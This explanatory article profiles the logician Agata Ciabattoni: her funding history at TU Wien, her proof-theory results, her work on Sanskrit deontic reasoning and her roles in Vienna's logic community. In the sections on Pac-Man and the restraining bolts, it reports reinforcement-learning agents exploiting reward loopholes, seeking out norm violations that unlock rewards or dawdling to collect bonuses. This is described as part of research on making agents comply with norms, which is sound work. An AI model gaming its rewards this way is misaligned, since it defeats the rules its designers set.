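# Agata Ciabattoni: career, research and links to digital humanism in Vienna

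## How did Agata Ciabattoni become a professor in Vienna?

Agata Ciabattoni is an Italian logician and a full professor in the Faculty of Informatics at TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology. According to her TU Wien staff page, her chair is in non-classical logics in computer science, and she heads the faculty's research unit for Theory and Logic. She also co-chairs the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms (VCLA), a research centre there. Most of her work concerns non-classical logics, which depart from the standard logic in which every statement is either true or false. In recent years she has applied them to Sanskrit philosophy and to the problem of getting AI systems to follow norms. One of her current projects has funding from a call on digital humanism, a movement with roots in Vienna which holds that human values and needs should shape technology.

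She came to Vienna in 2000 on a two-year fellowship. For the next twelve years she had no professorship and funded her research largely with grants she had won herself.

### The logic she works on

Classical logic, the logic of school mathematics, gives every statement one of two values, true or false. A non-classical logic drops this assumption or another that classical logic makes. Fuzzy logic, Ciabattoni's first subject in Vienna, lets a statement such as "the soup is hot" be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose the soup is hot to degree 0.6. On one common definition, "the soup is not hot" is then true to degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and an "or" statement is as true as the truer of its two halves. So "the soup is hot or it is not hot" is true only to degree 0.6, whereas in classical logic any statement of this form is true. Since this classical law can fail, logicians have to work out which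 others still hold and how to reason with them.

Much of that job falls to proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects. Proof theorists care less about whether a conclusion is true than about which steps its proof uses and whether a shorter or more direct proof exists. Suppose someone wants to show that the bakery is closed today, a Sunday. She first establishes that every shop in the street closes on Sundays, and then applies this to the bakery. The general claim is a lemma, an intermediate result, and it is a detour here because she could have argued about the bakery alone. Logicians call the step that brings in a lemma a "cut". Cut-elimination is the result that anything provable in a given system can be proved without cuts.

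Removing cuts matters because, in a typical proof without them, every statement is part of the premises or of the conclusion. Logicians call a proof system with this property analytic. A computer program searching for a proof in such a system never has to guess a lemma from outside. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen established cut-elimination for classical logic in the 1930s, but the result isn't guaranteed for a new non-classical logic, so someone has to find rules for which it holds.

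Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its textbook form, obligation is enough to define the other two: an act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. The subject is awkward because people break rules. "You must not park here" stays in force when a car is parked there, so a logic of obligation can't let anyone infer from "this ought to be so" that it is so. The same sign may also require anyone who does park there to pay a fine. That duty applies only once somebody has broken the first rule, and logics that treat obligation too simply run into paradoxes in such cases. Ruhr University Bochum's short biography, *Agata Ciabattoni*, dates her work in the field from 2017, long after the events that made her a professor.

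### From Ripatransone to Vienna

Ciabattoni is from Ripatransone, a hill town in the Marche region of central Italy. She studied computer science at the University of Bologna and graduated in 1994, according to Ruhr University Bochum. She received her doctorate in computer science from the University of Milan in 2000. Her supervisor was Daniele Mundici, a specialist in many-valued logics, which have more than two truth values and include fuzzy logic. Her dissertation was titled *Proof-theory in many-valued logics*, and most of her work over the next ten years was on the same subject.

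In the year of her doctorate she moved to Vienna with a Marie Curie Individual Fellowship, a European Commission grant that pays researchers to work in another country. Her project was on the proof theory of first-order fuzzy logics. "First-order" means that the logic can also speak about "all" and "some", so that it covers "every soup on the menu is hot" as well as statements about a single bowl. She had planned to stay for the length of the fellowship. "The two years doubled and doubled again, and again", she writes on her own page at TU Wien, with a smiley after it. (Three doublings would make sixteen years. By 2026 it was twenty-six.)

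### Twelve years on project money

A series of grant applications lies behind the joke. On the same page she says that after the fellowship she continued her research "through projects she secured herself", and her list of grants at TU Wien supports this. The table shows the grants she led up to and including the START prize, with amounts where she states them.

| Years | Funder | Project | Amount |
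|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | European Commission (Marie Curie fellowship) | Proof theory of first-order fuzzy logics | – |
| 2003–2005 | Austrian Science Fund, FWF (Charlotte Bühler scholarship) | Generating analytic calculi for non-classical logics | – |
| 2006–2009 | FWF | Semantic characterization of cut-elimination | €237,000 |
| 2007–2008 | Austrian exchange service, OeAD (joint project with France) | The realm of cut elimination | – |
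| 2008–2012 | Vienna Science and Technology Fund, WWTF | Fuzzy logic: from mathematics to medical applications | €444,000 |
| 2011–2019 | FWF (START prize) | Non classical proofs: theory, applications and tools | €960,000 |

The FWF is Austria's national funder of basic research, and the WWTF funds research in the city of Vienna. Each grant began before the previous one ended or in the following calendar year, with the thinnest coverage around 2005 and 2006. Her TU Wien staff page lists two more FWF projects from around that time, one on decision procedures for fuzzy logics (2003–2005) and one on the automated analysis of mathematical proofs (2005–2007). Neither is on her own list of projects she led, which is only a selection, so other people may well have led them. Neither list includes an Elise Richter fellowship, an FWF award for women working towards a professorship, and there is no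 good reason to credit her with one.

A Marie Curie fellowship or a scholarship supports one person, but the cut-elimination project of 2006 made her a principal investigator, responsible to the funder for a whole budget. The WWTF project was then her first substantial work outside pure logic. It was funded through a call named "Mathematics and ...", which invited mathematicians to team up with another field. Her partner was P. Adlassnig of the Medical University of Vienna. Fuzzy logic has an obvious appeal for doctors, since a patient's fever or pain is rarely a yes-or-no matter.

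The Charlotte Bühler scholarship was meant to help women complete a habilitation, a second qualification after the doctorate that is customary in the German-speaking countries and some of their neighbours. The candidate submits a body of independent research, reviewers from the field assess it, and the university then grants the *venia docendi*, the right to teach the subject independently. A habilitation brings no job or salary, but it has long been the usual qualification for a chair. It still counted a decade later, when the University of Vienna advertised for a professor of mathematical logic. The advert, DMANET's *Professor in Mathematical Logic Taking into Account the Foundations of Computer Science* (2018), asked candidates for a habilitation as well as a doctorate and postdoctoral experience.

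Ciabattoni received her habilitation from TU Wien in 2007, two years after the scholarship ended. This formally qualified her for a professorship, but she continued to depend on project funding for another five years.

### The START prize

The way out was the START prize, which the FWF awarded her in 2011. The programme offered up to €1.2 million over six years to let researchers a few years past the doctorate build their own groups and plan for the long term. Winners have to spend the money on research in Austria, and most of it goes on salaries for doctoral students and postdocs, as Christoph Kratky, the FWF's president at the time, explained in *START-Projekte und Wittgenstein-Preise 2006–2010* (2011), a brochure the fund published with the science ministry (BMWF).

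START applicants propose a research project, whereas candidates for the FWF's Wittgenstein Award for established scientists are nominated by others. A jury of 14 internationally known researchers chose the winners after about 15 shortlisted applicants had defended their plans at a hearing. BMWF and FWF put the success rate below 10 percent, though a later FWF statement gives about 13 percent for 2002 to 2014. *Evaluation START Programme & Wittgenstein Award*, an outside review by Fraunhofer ISI, concluded that no other grant for junior researchers in Austria carried more money or prestige.

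Ciabattoni was well into her career for a "junior" researcher, and she was lucky that the eligibility rules had changed. Until 2007 nobody over 35 could apply, which would have excluded her, since she had finished her first degree in 1994 and must have been well past 35 by 2011. The FWF then replaced the age limit with a requirement that applicants be between two and ten years past their doctorate. Hers dated from 2000. The call after her award closed in October 2011, so if the previous round kept to a similar calendar, she applied in the autumn of 2010, at the end of the ten years and perhaps at her last opportunity.

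Two other conditions suited her. The Medical University of Innsbruck's *Newsletter 26 07 2011* (2011), which advertised that next call to its staff, noted that the grant could cover the applicant's own salary and that professors could not apply. The programme was therefore meant for people in roughly her position, with a strong research record but no professorship.

The science minister and Kratky announced the 2011 START winners on June 21, according to IST Austria's *Michael Sixt receives START grant* (2011), which is about another winner, a cell biologist. Ciabattoni appears to have been the only woman in the group, which would have been a step back for the programme. Women had led two of the first 49 START projects, but their share rose to nearly 30 percent for 2006 to 2010, and in 2010 they were half of the winners. The recovery after 2011 was modest at best, since women received 16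 percent of all START projects from 1996 to 2014, by the FWF's count.

Her project, "Non classical proofs: Theory, Applications and Tools", received €960,000, less than the maximum but more than the cut-elimination and medical projects combined. It ran from December 2011 to November 2019, eight years instead of the usual six. The title covers nearly everything she had worked on since Milan, but she could now work on a larger scale because she could employ people and didn't have to write the next application while the current grant was running out.

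### Associate professor, then full professor

In 2012 TU Wien made her an associate professor, which in Austria is normally a permanent post. Her page at TU Wien says this was "thanks to her START prize". She doesn't explain how the prize led to the post, and the programme's published terms didn't require universities to offer winners a job. TU Wien probably wanted to keep her from leaving for a university abroad. By 2010, foreign universities had appointed 18 of the 82 START winners, and in the 2011 brochure Kratky complained that more and more of them were leaving Austria for a chair abroad just before or after their projects ended. He wanted the country to offer such people proper careers. Ciabattoni had already spent eleven years in Vienna on temporary funding when she won the prize, so the university had an obvious reason to offer her a post early. This is an inference, but it fits the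 timing, since the post came within about a year of the award.

The date of her last promotion, from associate to full professor, is less certain. VCLA (2018), a report on 2016 and 2017 published in December 2018, already describes her as a full professor when it introduces her as the centre's new co-chair. TU Wien's *Neue Professor_innen seit 2019*, a running list of new associate and full professors starting in February 2019, does not include her. She was therefore promoted between 2012 and the end of 2018, quite possibly near the end of that period.

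In 2017 Ciabattoni gave a talk called "How to Reach Heaven: Different career paths" at a mentoring workshop for logicians in Reykjavik.

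## What has she worked on, and with whom?

Ciabattoni began with proofs in fuzzy and other non-classical logics. She later studied obligations, first those in Sanskrit texts and then those that a learning machine ought to respect. She has kept working on proof theory. Hypersequents, which she used early on for fuzzy logic, later proved useful in deontic logic too.

### From axioms to rules

Logicians often define a new logic by adding an axiom to an old one. This is quick, but it makes proofs hard to find. The main rule in such a system is modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". Anyone who wants to prove B must find a suitable A, which may have little to do with B.

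Gentzen got around this in 1935 with the sequent calculus. A sequent such as Γ ⇒ C means that the conclusion C follows from the assumptions listed in Γ, and each rule leads from one or more sequents to a new one. The cut rule leads from Γ ⇒ A and A, Δ ⇒ C to Γ, Δ ⇒ C. Here A is the lemma, which drops out of the resulting sequent. Cut is the only rule in which a formula drops out like this in Gentzen's systems for classical logic and intuitionistic logic (which doesn't accept "A or not A" as a general law), so their cut-free proofs are analytic.

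Many logics don't fit this format. Gödel logic, one of the main fuzzy logics, is intuitionistic logic plus the axiom (A→B)∨(B→A), where → stands for "if ... then" and ∨ for "or". In Gödel logic, "if A then B" is fully true whenever B is at least as true as A. Suppose the soup is hot to degree 0.6 and the tea to degree 0.8. "If the soup is hot, the tea is hot" is then fully true. Given any two degrees, one is at least as large as the other, so the axiom always holds in Gödel logic. But it isn't a law of intuitionistic logic, and structural rules, which rearrange lists of formulas regardless of what the formulas contain, can capture only axioms that already hold there, at least in sequents with a single conclusion. The logician Richard Zach reported this result in a blog post, *More on Ciabattoni, Galatos, and Terui* (2008), with a summary supplied by Ciabattoni.

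A hypersequent is several sequents side by side, separated by bars that mean "or". Grigori Mints, Garrel Pottinger and Arnon Avron invented hypersequents independently, and Avron found a hypersequent rule that has the same effect as the Gödel axiom. Others then found rules for other logics, but each time someone had to guess the right rule and prove cut-elimination anew.

Ciabattoni replaced the guessing with a general method, together with Nikolaos Galatos of the University of Denver and Kazushige Terui of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. They presented it in *From axioms to analytic rules in nonclassical logics* (2008), where they warned that the old way could cause "a combinatorial explosion on the number of the papers to be produced". For the Gödel axiom the method goes roughly like this:

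1. Write the axiom as a sequent without assumptions: ⇒ (A→B)∨(B→A).
2. Turn the "or" into a bar: ⇒ A→B | ⇒ B→A.
3. Move the first half of each implication to the left: A ⇒ B | B ⇒ A.
4. Put other formulas in place of A and B. If Γ ⇒ A and B, Δ ⇒ C both hold, the left-hand sequent becomes Γ, Δ ⇒ C. If Σ ⇒ B and A, Θ ⇒ D both hold, the right-hand one becomes Σ, Θ ⇒ D.
5. Remove A and B from these four conditions by cutting them against each other. Γ ⇒ A and A, Θ ⇒ D give Γ, Θ ⇒ D, while Σ ⇒ B and B, Δ ⇒ C give Σ, Δ ⇒ C.

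The resulting rule leads from Σ, Δ ⇒ C and Γ, Θ ⇒ D to the hypersequent Γ, Δ ⇒ C | Σ, Θ ⇒ D, with Γ and Σ swapped. This is Avron's "communication" rule. Swapping the left-hand sides of the trivial sequents B ⇒ B and A ⇒ A gives A ⇒ B | B ⇒ A again, so the rule recovers the axiom. Since A and B no longer appear in the rule, no formula drops out when it is applied, and cut-elimination still holds. Ciabattoni, Galatos and Terui proved this for all rules of this kind at once.

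Every step is mechanical, so a computer can do the work. The method also gave the first analytic calculus for a fuzzy logic called weak nilpotent minimum logic. The three researchers sorted axioms into levels by how often two groups of connectives alternate inside them. They could handle only the lower levels, which exclude the characteristic axiom of Łukasiewicz logic, another leading fuzzy logic.

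Their proof of cut-elimination used algebra, and a small field, algebraic proof theory, grew out of this. *Algebraic proof theory for LE-logics* (2018), by other researchers, describes its aim as a deep integration of proof theory and algebraic logic. Each of these logics has a matching class of algebras, which may or may not be closed under completions. A completion fills the gaps in an ordered structure, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between the fractions. Ciabattoni, Straßburger and Terui point out that a strong form of cut-elimination is possible only if the completed algebras still belong to the class, so there is no point in looking for rules that allow it when they don't.

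### Keeping a few cuts

The extra structure of hypersequents makes it harder to prove things about a logic. With Timo Lang and Revantha Ramanayake, Ciabattoni has tried keeping ordinary sequents and allowing some cuts instead. Both men come from her group at TU Wien, where Lang wrote his doctorate under her and Chris Fermüller, and Ramanayake was a postdoc before he moved to Groningen.

In *Bounded-analytic sequent calculi and embeddings for hypersequent logics* (2021), Ciabattoni, Lang and Ramanayake showed that intuitionistic logic needs only a limited set of lemmas to prove everything Gödel logic proves. The lemmas are copies of the axiom (A→B)∨(B→A) in which A and B are parts of the statement to be proved. A statement with ten parts gives at most 100 such copies. A program still has to choose among lemmas, but only from a finite list. The three used this approach to show that a computer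 can decide what is provable in a large family of related logics, and to put a limit on how long that takes.

Their best-known joint result concerns tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and the future. In the usual sequent calculus for its basic version, Kt, cuts can't be eliminated. Logicians already knew that every provable statement has an analytic proof, but their argument relied on the meaning of the formulas and didn't show how to turn an existing proof into an analytic one. Ciabattoni, Lang and Ramanayake found the first algorithm that does this. According to TU Wien Informatics' *Best Paper Award at TABLEAUX 2025* (2025), their paper won a best paper award in Reykjavik at TABLEAUX, the main conference for this style of automated reasoning. It was her third prize-winning paper in two months, according to VCLA's *Best Paper Awards at TABLEAUX 2025* (2025).

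### Commands in the Vedas

In May 2017 Ciabattoni started a project combining mathematics with Mīmāṃsā, a school of Sanskrit philosophy that worked out how to interpret the commands in the Vedas, the sacred texts of ancient India. She started it with Elisa Freschi, a Sanskrit scholar then at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The WWTF funded it through its "Mathematics and ..." programme, which had already paid for her medical project. TU Wien gives the budget as €628,000.

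The school's authors treated the Vedas as beyond correction. If two commands clashed, nobody could repeal one of them, so interpreters needed principles for deciding which to follow. They stated these in general terms, which makes them attractive to a logician. Kumārila, who wrote in the 7th century, discussed the principle of preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) call it the economy principle in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*.

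In textbook deontic logic, any act that is not forbidden is permitted. Mīmāṃsā authors also define permission more narrowly than this. In their view, an act that was never forbidden needs no permission. They treat a permission as an exception to some other command, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) note in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*.

The school also had its own version of the gentle murder paradox, a puzzle James Forrester published in 1984. In Forrester's puzzle, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Smith murders Jones, so it seems to follow that he must do it gently. In textbook deontic logic, an obligation extends to everything it logically implies. Murdering Jones gently implies murdering him, so Smith is obliged to murder Jones, which contradicts the rule against murdering him.

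The Sanskrit counterpart is the śyena, a ritual that the Vedas prescribe for someone who wants to kill an enemy, although they also forbid violence. Ciabattoni and Freschi analysed it in *The Gentle Murder Paradox in Sanskrit Philosophy* (2021) with Kees van Berkel, Francesca Gulisano and M. Olszewski. Mīmāṃsā authors disagreed about the solution. For Maṇḍana, one of the school's leading thinkers, a command to perform a ritual amounts to a statement that the ritual is a means to a certain result. The śyena is then an effective way to kill an enemy, but killing remains forbidden. His reading creates no obligation to use violence, so no contradiction follows. The solution works only if the commands in question are statements about means, and one can doubt that "murder gently" is one. Still, it is an alternative to weakening the logic, and it is many centuries older than Forrester's paper.

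### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Her work on AI agents grew directly out of this project, and TU Wien files her main paper on the video game Pac-Man under "Indian Sacred Texts". The paper's first author, Emery Neufeld, was a doctoral student whom Ciabattoni supervised with Ezio Bartocci, a TU Wien specialist in cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical machinery). The fourth author was Guido Governatori, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO.

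Their agent learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards and penalties. Such an agent learns to do whatever earns points, whether or not it is allowed. The four therefore added a "normative supervisor", a program that checks the agent's options before each move. It passes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, along with the norms, to a theorem prover for deontic logic. It also needs rules that link norms to moves, for instance that going north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within reach in that direction. The supervisor then removes the forbidden moves, and the agent picks the one it rates highest from the rest. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor scores the moves by how many rules they fit and how many they defeat, a method inspired by Kumārila's economy principle.

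In Pac-Man, eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points. The researchers banned eating any ghosts in a "vegan" version of the game and banned eating only the blue ones in a "vegetarian" version. They trained an agent on 250 games and ran 1,000 test games for each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
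|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 0.79 |
| Vegan, and no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, and no entering the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 / 0 |

The vegan agent won about as often as the unsupervised one and ate about 98 percent fewer ghosts. Most of its remaining violations happened when two edible ghosts had trapped it. The result in the last row was expected, since the forbidden areas also contained ordinary food that Pac-Man needs to win. The result in the row above is more worrying because a win was possible. The agent failed partly because it had learned to play without the supervisor, so its training didn't account for the moves the supervisor would block. It could keep heading for a forbidden pellet, get stuck and stay there until a ghost ate it.

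Another test showed how an agent can profit from a loophole. The researchers allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm. It committed 55 violations in 1,000 games but ate 97 ghosts, and it got into hopeless situations more often than before because those situations now led to rewards. They also tried a gentle murder norm, under which Pac-Man must be standing still if it eats a ghost. In a position where every move risked eating one, the supervisor recommended standing still.

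### Restraining bolts

These failures suggested teaching the norms during training, which became one of the aims of TAIGER (Training and Guiding AI Agents with Ethical Rules). Ciabattoni leads this project with Bartocci and Thomas Eiter, a TU Wien specialist in knowledge representation. It runs from May 2023 to April 2027 with €799,570, according to WWTF's *Training and Guiding AI Agents with Ethical Rules*. (Her own page has the sum as "799.57 euro", which would be a tight budget for four years.)

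Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan started from the restraining bolt, a technique that Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues published in 2019 and named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. The designer writes requirements in temporal logic, and the agent earns a bonus whenever it satisfies one. This works badly for conditional norms. A driver obeys "if there are pedestrians at the crossing, stop" whenever there are no pedestrians, so an agent can earn bonuses without having to do anything.

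In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues gave an example in which no bonus works. A merchant gathers goods on a small map, sells them at a market and must not take wood from trees. The bonus has to be above 103.1 points to make him leave the wood alone, but below 60 to stop him from dawdling on the way to collect more bonuses. They therefore punished violations instead, so that a merchant who breaks no norm gains nothing by waiting.

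Normative restraining bolts, as the researchers called them, could also handle duties that arise from a violation. Under the norms, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked him in one, hand over his goods. He couldn't avoid the first area, so he crossed it and gave up his goods there, then avoided the second. But the researchers had found the punishments, 5 and 120 points, by trial and error. Unlike the supervisor, the bolts also required retraining the agent whenever a norm changed, and the researchers couldn't guarantee that the best strategy would break as few norms as possible.

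The next version, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), by the same three researchers, deals with all three problems but has a drawback. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent pursues several goals at once. Each norm is a separate goal, and the designer ranks the norms. An algorithm finds the strategies that are best under at least one set of punishments. It keeps the ones that break the top norm least, then among those the ones that break the second norm least, and so on. Finally, it calculates the smallest punishments that make the agent prefer the chosen strategy. An agent that learns optimally with these punishments is certain to respect the ranking.

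They tested this on a larger merchant map in three experiments:

- The merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid danger. The computed punishments were 15.5 and 57.5. He crossed one dangerous area because there was no other way to the market, and avoided a second although the route through it offered more goods. With only the ban on danger, he circled near his home until time ran out.
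- For the bandit norms, the algorithm arrived at 2.9 and 67.7 points, well below the hand-picked 5 and 120, and the merchant behaved as before.
- The merchant could not take wood at first, but after 15 steps he was allowed to if he had none. He left the first tree alone, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban again. The researchers could switch the exception on without retraining him.

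In the sunset test, the less important norm, the ban on danger, has the larger punishment. That punishment probably has to outweigh the extra goods along the dangerous route, whereas the merchant earns money at the market anyway.

The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, one of the largest AI conferences, in Montreal in August 2025. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld explained it to a wider audience with examples from road traffic. The method is still far from ready for real traffic. Computing the punishments for the sunset test, which involved two norms on a small grid, took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

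Neufeld has since worked on this problem without Ciabattoni. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) combined restraining bolts with neural networks and tested them on Pac-Man again, using a different maze. Their best vegan agent broke the norm less than once per 1,000 games on average, while an agent without norms broke it about 3.7 times per game. Because exact calculation was infeasible, they had to search for good punishments by sampling. They also dropped the strict ranking. They argue that if nothing may outweigh avoiding collisions, a self-driving car should never leave the garage. This is a serious objection to the 2025 method, because almost any useful machine runs some small risk of breaking its most important norm.

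### Different kinds of "if"

Ciabattoni's other current projects are closer to pure logic. Since January 2024 she has led the FWF-funded Austrian part of LoDEx (Logical Methods for Deontic Explanations), with Leon van der Torre in Luxembourg and Christian Strasser in Germany as partners. The project aims to use logic to explain why something is obligatory or forbidden, which isn't clear from an agent's learned behaviour alone.

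A paper from LoDEx won the best student paper prize at JELIA, a European conference on logic in AI, in 2025. Ciabattoni wrote it with her doctoral student Dmitry Rozplokhas and with Matteo Tesi, who held a Marie Curie fellowship in her group. The paper is about conditional logics, which cover kinds of "if" that classical logic handles badly. TU Wien Informatics' *Best Student Paper Prize at JELIA 2025!* (2025) lists four kinds: "typically, if A, then B", "if A were the case, then B would be", "B is obligatory under condition A" and "A causes B". Logicians have mostly studied these separately, although their logics are closely related.

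The three authors built a sequent calculus for one basic conditional logic. If a statement has no proof, the calculus can supply a counterexample. For a related logic of obligation they needed hypersequents, which Ciabattoni had used for fuzzy logic in 2008. Her FWF project on the subject, which the university lists as *Exploring Conditional Logics via Proof Theory*, began in July 2026 and runs until June 2030.

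## What has she helped to run in Vienna's logic community?

Ciabattoni has co-chaired VCLA since December 2017 and sits on the board of a national AI research cluster. She has also helped to run three doctoral programmes. The first began in 2010, when she had no permanent post at the university.

### The Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms

Stefan Szeider, who studies algorithms, and Helmut Veith, who used logic to check software for errors, founded VCLA at TU Wien in September 2011 and opened it in January 2012. They led it together until Veith died in March 2016. Ciabattoni became its elected co-chair in December 2017, when the centre also reorganised its board, according to VCLA's *Annual Report 2023/2024*. TU Wien Informatics still lists her and Szeider as the chairs.

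Six of the faculty's research groups, including Ciabattoni's, host VCLA, which aims to bring logicians from different countries together and explain their work to outsiders. Its programme for the year to September 2024 included eleven talks and an international prize for student theses, with a fund of €2,000. The centre also awards a stipend, named after Veith, to women taking a master's degree in computer science at TU Wien. That year 180 people applied, and the committee could not pick just one. The Wolfgang Pauli Institute, which co-funds the stipend, put in more money, and four women received it. VCLA also sets a logic puzzle at the Vienna Ball of Sciences. In 2024 guests had to work out the CO2 emissions of five travellers crossing Europe.

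VCLA's LogicLounge series holds public discussions in cafés and bars. In 2022 the guest was the AI researcher Stuart Russell, invited to talk about the risks of AI (*LogicLounge 2022 with Stuart J. Russell*, 2022). A year later Carla Gomes and Bart Selman of Cornell University discussed ChatGPT. According to VCLA's *Annual Report 2022/2023* (2024), someone asked what role logic still had in AI, and Selman was sceptical. Gomes disagreed and told the audience to keep working on symbolic logic because ChatGPT lacked it.

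The co-chairs are responsible for strategy, but an executive board of six, which includes both of them, coordinates the centre in consultation with a local board of seven and with advice from seven outside experts. Ciabattoni therefore probably makes decisions more by agreement than on her own authority. Other people also do much of the visible work. For example, Shqiponja Ahmetaj and Anela Lolic chaired the 2024 thesis awards, and Sarah Kriesche, a radio journalist, moderates the LogicLounge in Vienna.

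Ciabattoni's own role is clearest in two events from January 2023. On World Logic Day, she and Szeider moderated an online lecture by the logician Dov Gabbay, who argued that the old logic must "adapt, evolve, or die". Twelve days later, she hosted a two-day workshop for a European research network on digital forensics, the analysis of electronic evidence. One speaker described how the Bank of Italy uses logic-based software against money laundering.

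### Three doctoral programmes

The first programme, Mathematical Logic in Computer Science, ran from 2010 to 2013 with ten positions. Ciabattoni's list at TU Wien shows that she was one of the programme's ten convenors, the researchers in charge. Szeider and Veith were also convenors, so she was working with VCLA's founders before the centre existed.

In 2014 Szeider and Veith set up a larger successor, the doctoral college Logical Methods in Computer Science, or LogiCS. The FWF paid for it, and TU Wien ran it jointly with universities in Graz and Linz. It lasted until 2022 and took 78 doctoral students from 964 applicants, according to VCLA's *LogiCS@TUWien Programme*. Ciabattoni's own list covers only 2018 to 2022, with 16 positions and 16 convenors, which must be the second of the college's two funding rounds. But she was very probably involved from the start, because an advertisement,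 LogiCS's *Funded Doctoral Positions in Computer Science*, lists her as a faculty member alongside Matthias Baaz, who was no longer a convenor in the second round.

TU Wien alone runs the current programme, LogiCS@TUWien, and the European Union pays half the cost through a Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme. The university chose the 20 students from 137 eligible applications. They came from 12 countries, and six were women. Each has two supervisors, spends at least six months abroad and has four years to finish. The first started in July 2022 and the last in January 2023, so the programme is now near its end. Its researchers had published 57 papers by May 2024, according to *Logics for Computer Science Program at TU Wien*, its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

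Ciabattoni puts the budget at about €5.3 million for 13 investigators, or roughly €400,000 each, but CORDIS lists a total cost of €4,339,200, or about €217,000 per student. Her figure may include university money outside the EU budget.

She is one of five vice-chairs of LogiCS@TUWien, with responsibility for ethics. VCLA's *LogiCS Management Team* lists her title but not her duties. According to VCLA's *PhD Research Training*, every student must attend a training camp on the ethics of science and technology, problems specific to fields such as AI and data collection, and research integrity. The programme also produced two ethics reports for the EU on its three rounds of recruitment. She presumably oversees both the training and the reports.

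She is less likely to vet individual research projects, because TU Wien has a separate unit for responsible research. Its head, Marjo Rauhala, is in charge of setting up ethics review for the whole university, according to *AI Ethics*, a page by CAIML, TU Wien's centre for AI and machine learning. The vice-chair's post mainly concerns how young researchers are trained, so it is little evidence of Ciabattoni's own views on AI. She probably still holds the post, since the LogiCS@TUWien programme runs until 2027. The management page still lists her, but this is weak evidence because the page also still lists Anna Prianichnikova, who died in 2025, as programme manager. LogiCS@TUWien is separate from the Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism.

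### Her doctoral students

Ciabattoni lists seven students who have completed their doctorates. Their theses follow the same path as her own research, from proof theory towards norms.

| Student | Thesis | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Lara Spendier | Tools for the Investigation of Non-classical Logics | June 2015 |
| Paolo Baldi | Standard completeness: proof-theoretic and algebraic methods | August 2015 |
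| Francesco Genco | Intermediate logics and concurrent lambda-calculi | May 2019 |
| Francesca Gulisano | Normative reasoning in Mīmāṃsā | January 2021 |
| Tim Lyon | Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics | July 2021 |
| Kees van Berkel | A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning | March 2023 |
| Emery Neufeld | Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents | May 2023 |

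Gulisano got her degree from the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa and came to Vienna as a visiting student. Timo Lang, whom Ciabattoni co-supervised, isn't on the list. He now works at a Huawei research centre in Ireland that uses automated reasoning to prove that cloud services are secure. Neufeld still works on the subject of the thesis.

Van Berkel has stayed closest to her, as an assistant professor of AI ethics in the research unit she heads at TU Wien. In an interview for TU Wien Informatics' *#5QW*, he says that he began with economics and switched to philosophy after courses that included business ethics. He then took a master's degree in logic, followed by a doctorate at TU Wien, where he found people interested in both ethics and formal reasoning. He clearly didn't get his interest in ethics from Ciabattoni, but she more plausibly influenced his methods, since he uses deontic logic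 to study how reasoning changes when norms conflict or someone breaks them. His work on ethics audits, which check whether an AI system fits given values, goes well beyond her own research.

In spring 2025 Ciabattoni had four more doctoral students: Dmitry Rozplokhas, Josephine Dik, Dominik Pichler and Blaz Istenic Urh. The first three belong to LogiCS@TUWien. In 2023, a year after Rozplokhas started, he and Ciabattoni won the Ray Reiter Best Paper Prize at KR, a leading conference on knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how to store facts and rules in a form computers can reason with.

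### Bilateral AI

In June 2023 the Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence held a press conference on the state of the field in Austria. Sepp Hochreiter, a machine-learning researcher at Johannes Kepler University Linz, complained that Austria was in the "Champions League" for expertise but the "District League" for money, and he wanted at least €500 million for basic research. Ciabattoni also argued for basic research, drawing a comparison with the development of computers.

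Eleven months later the FWF approved a cluster of excellence called Bilateral AI, with Hochreiter as its head and Ciabattoni and Thomas Eiter on its board of directors. All seven researchers in the FWF's photograph of the launch had taken part in the press conference. The cluster is meant to combine machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. Its founders compare the two to the right and left halves of the brain. VCLA gives a simpler example, which is that people don't have to learn from experience which berries are poisonous because somebody tells them when they are young. Ciabattoni's supervised Pac-Man agent already combined the two approaches.

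The cluster, which runs until 2029, also has a research module on ethical AI systems, to which van Berkel belongs. VCLA still named Ciabattoni as a board member in autumn 2025, so she very likely remains one.

### Societies and the Summer of Logic

In spring 2025, she listed herself as a council member of the Association for Symbolic Logic, the main international society of logicians. Council terms are limited, so she may have left since. She also lists membership of the Wolfgang Pauli Institute. The Kurt Gödel Society, a Viennese association for logic, often works with VCLA and helps to fund its activities. Ciabattoni's documented link with the society is through this partnership.

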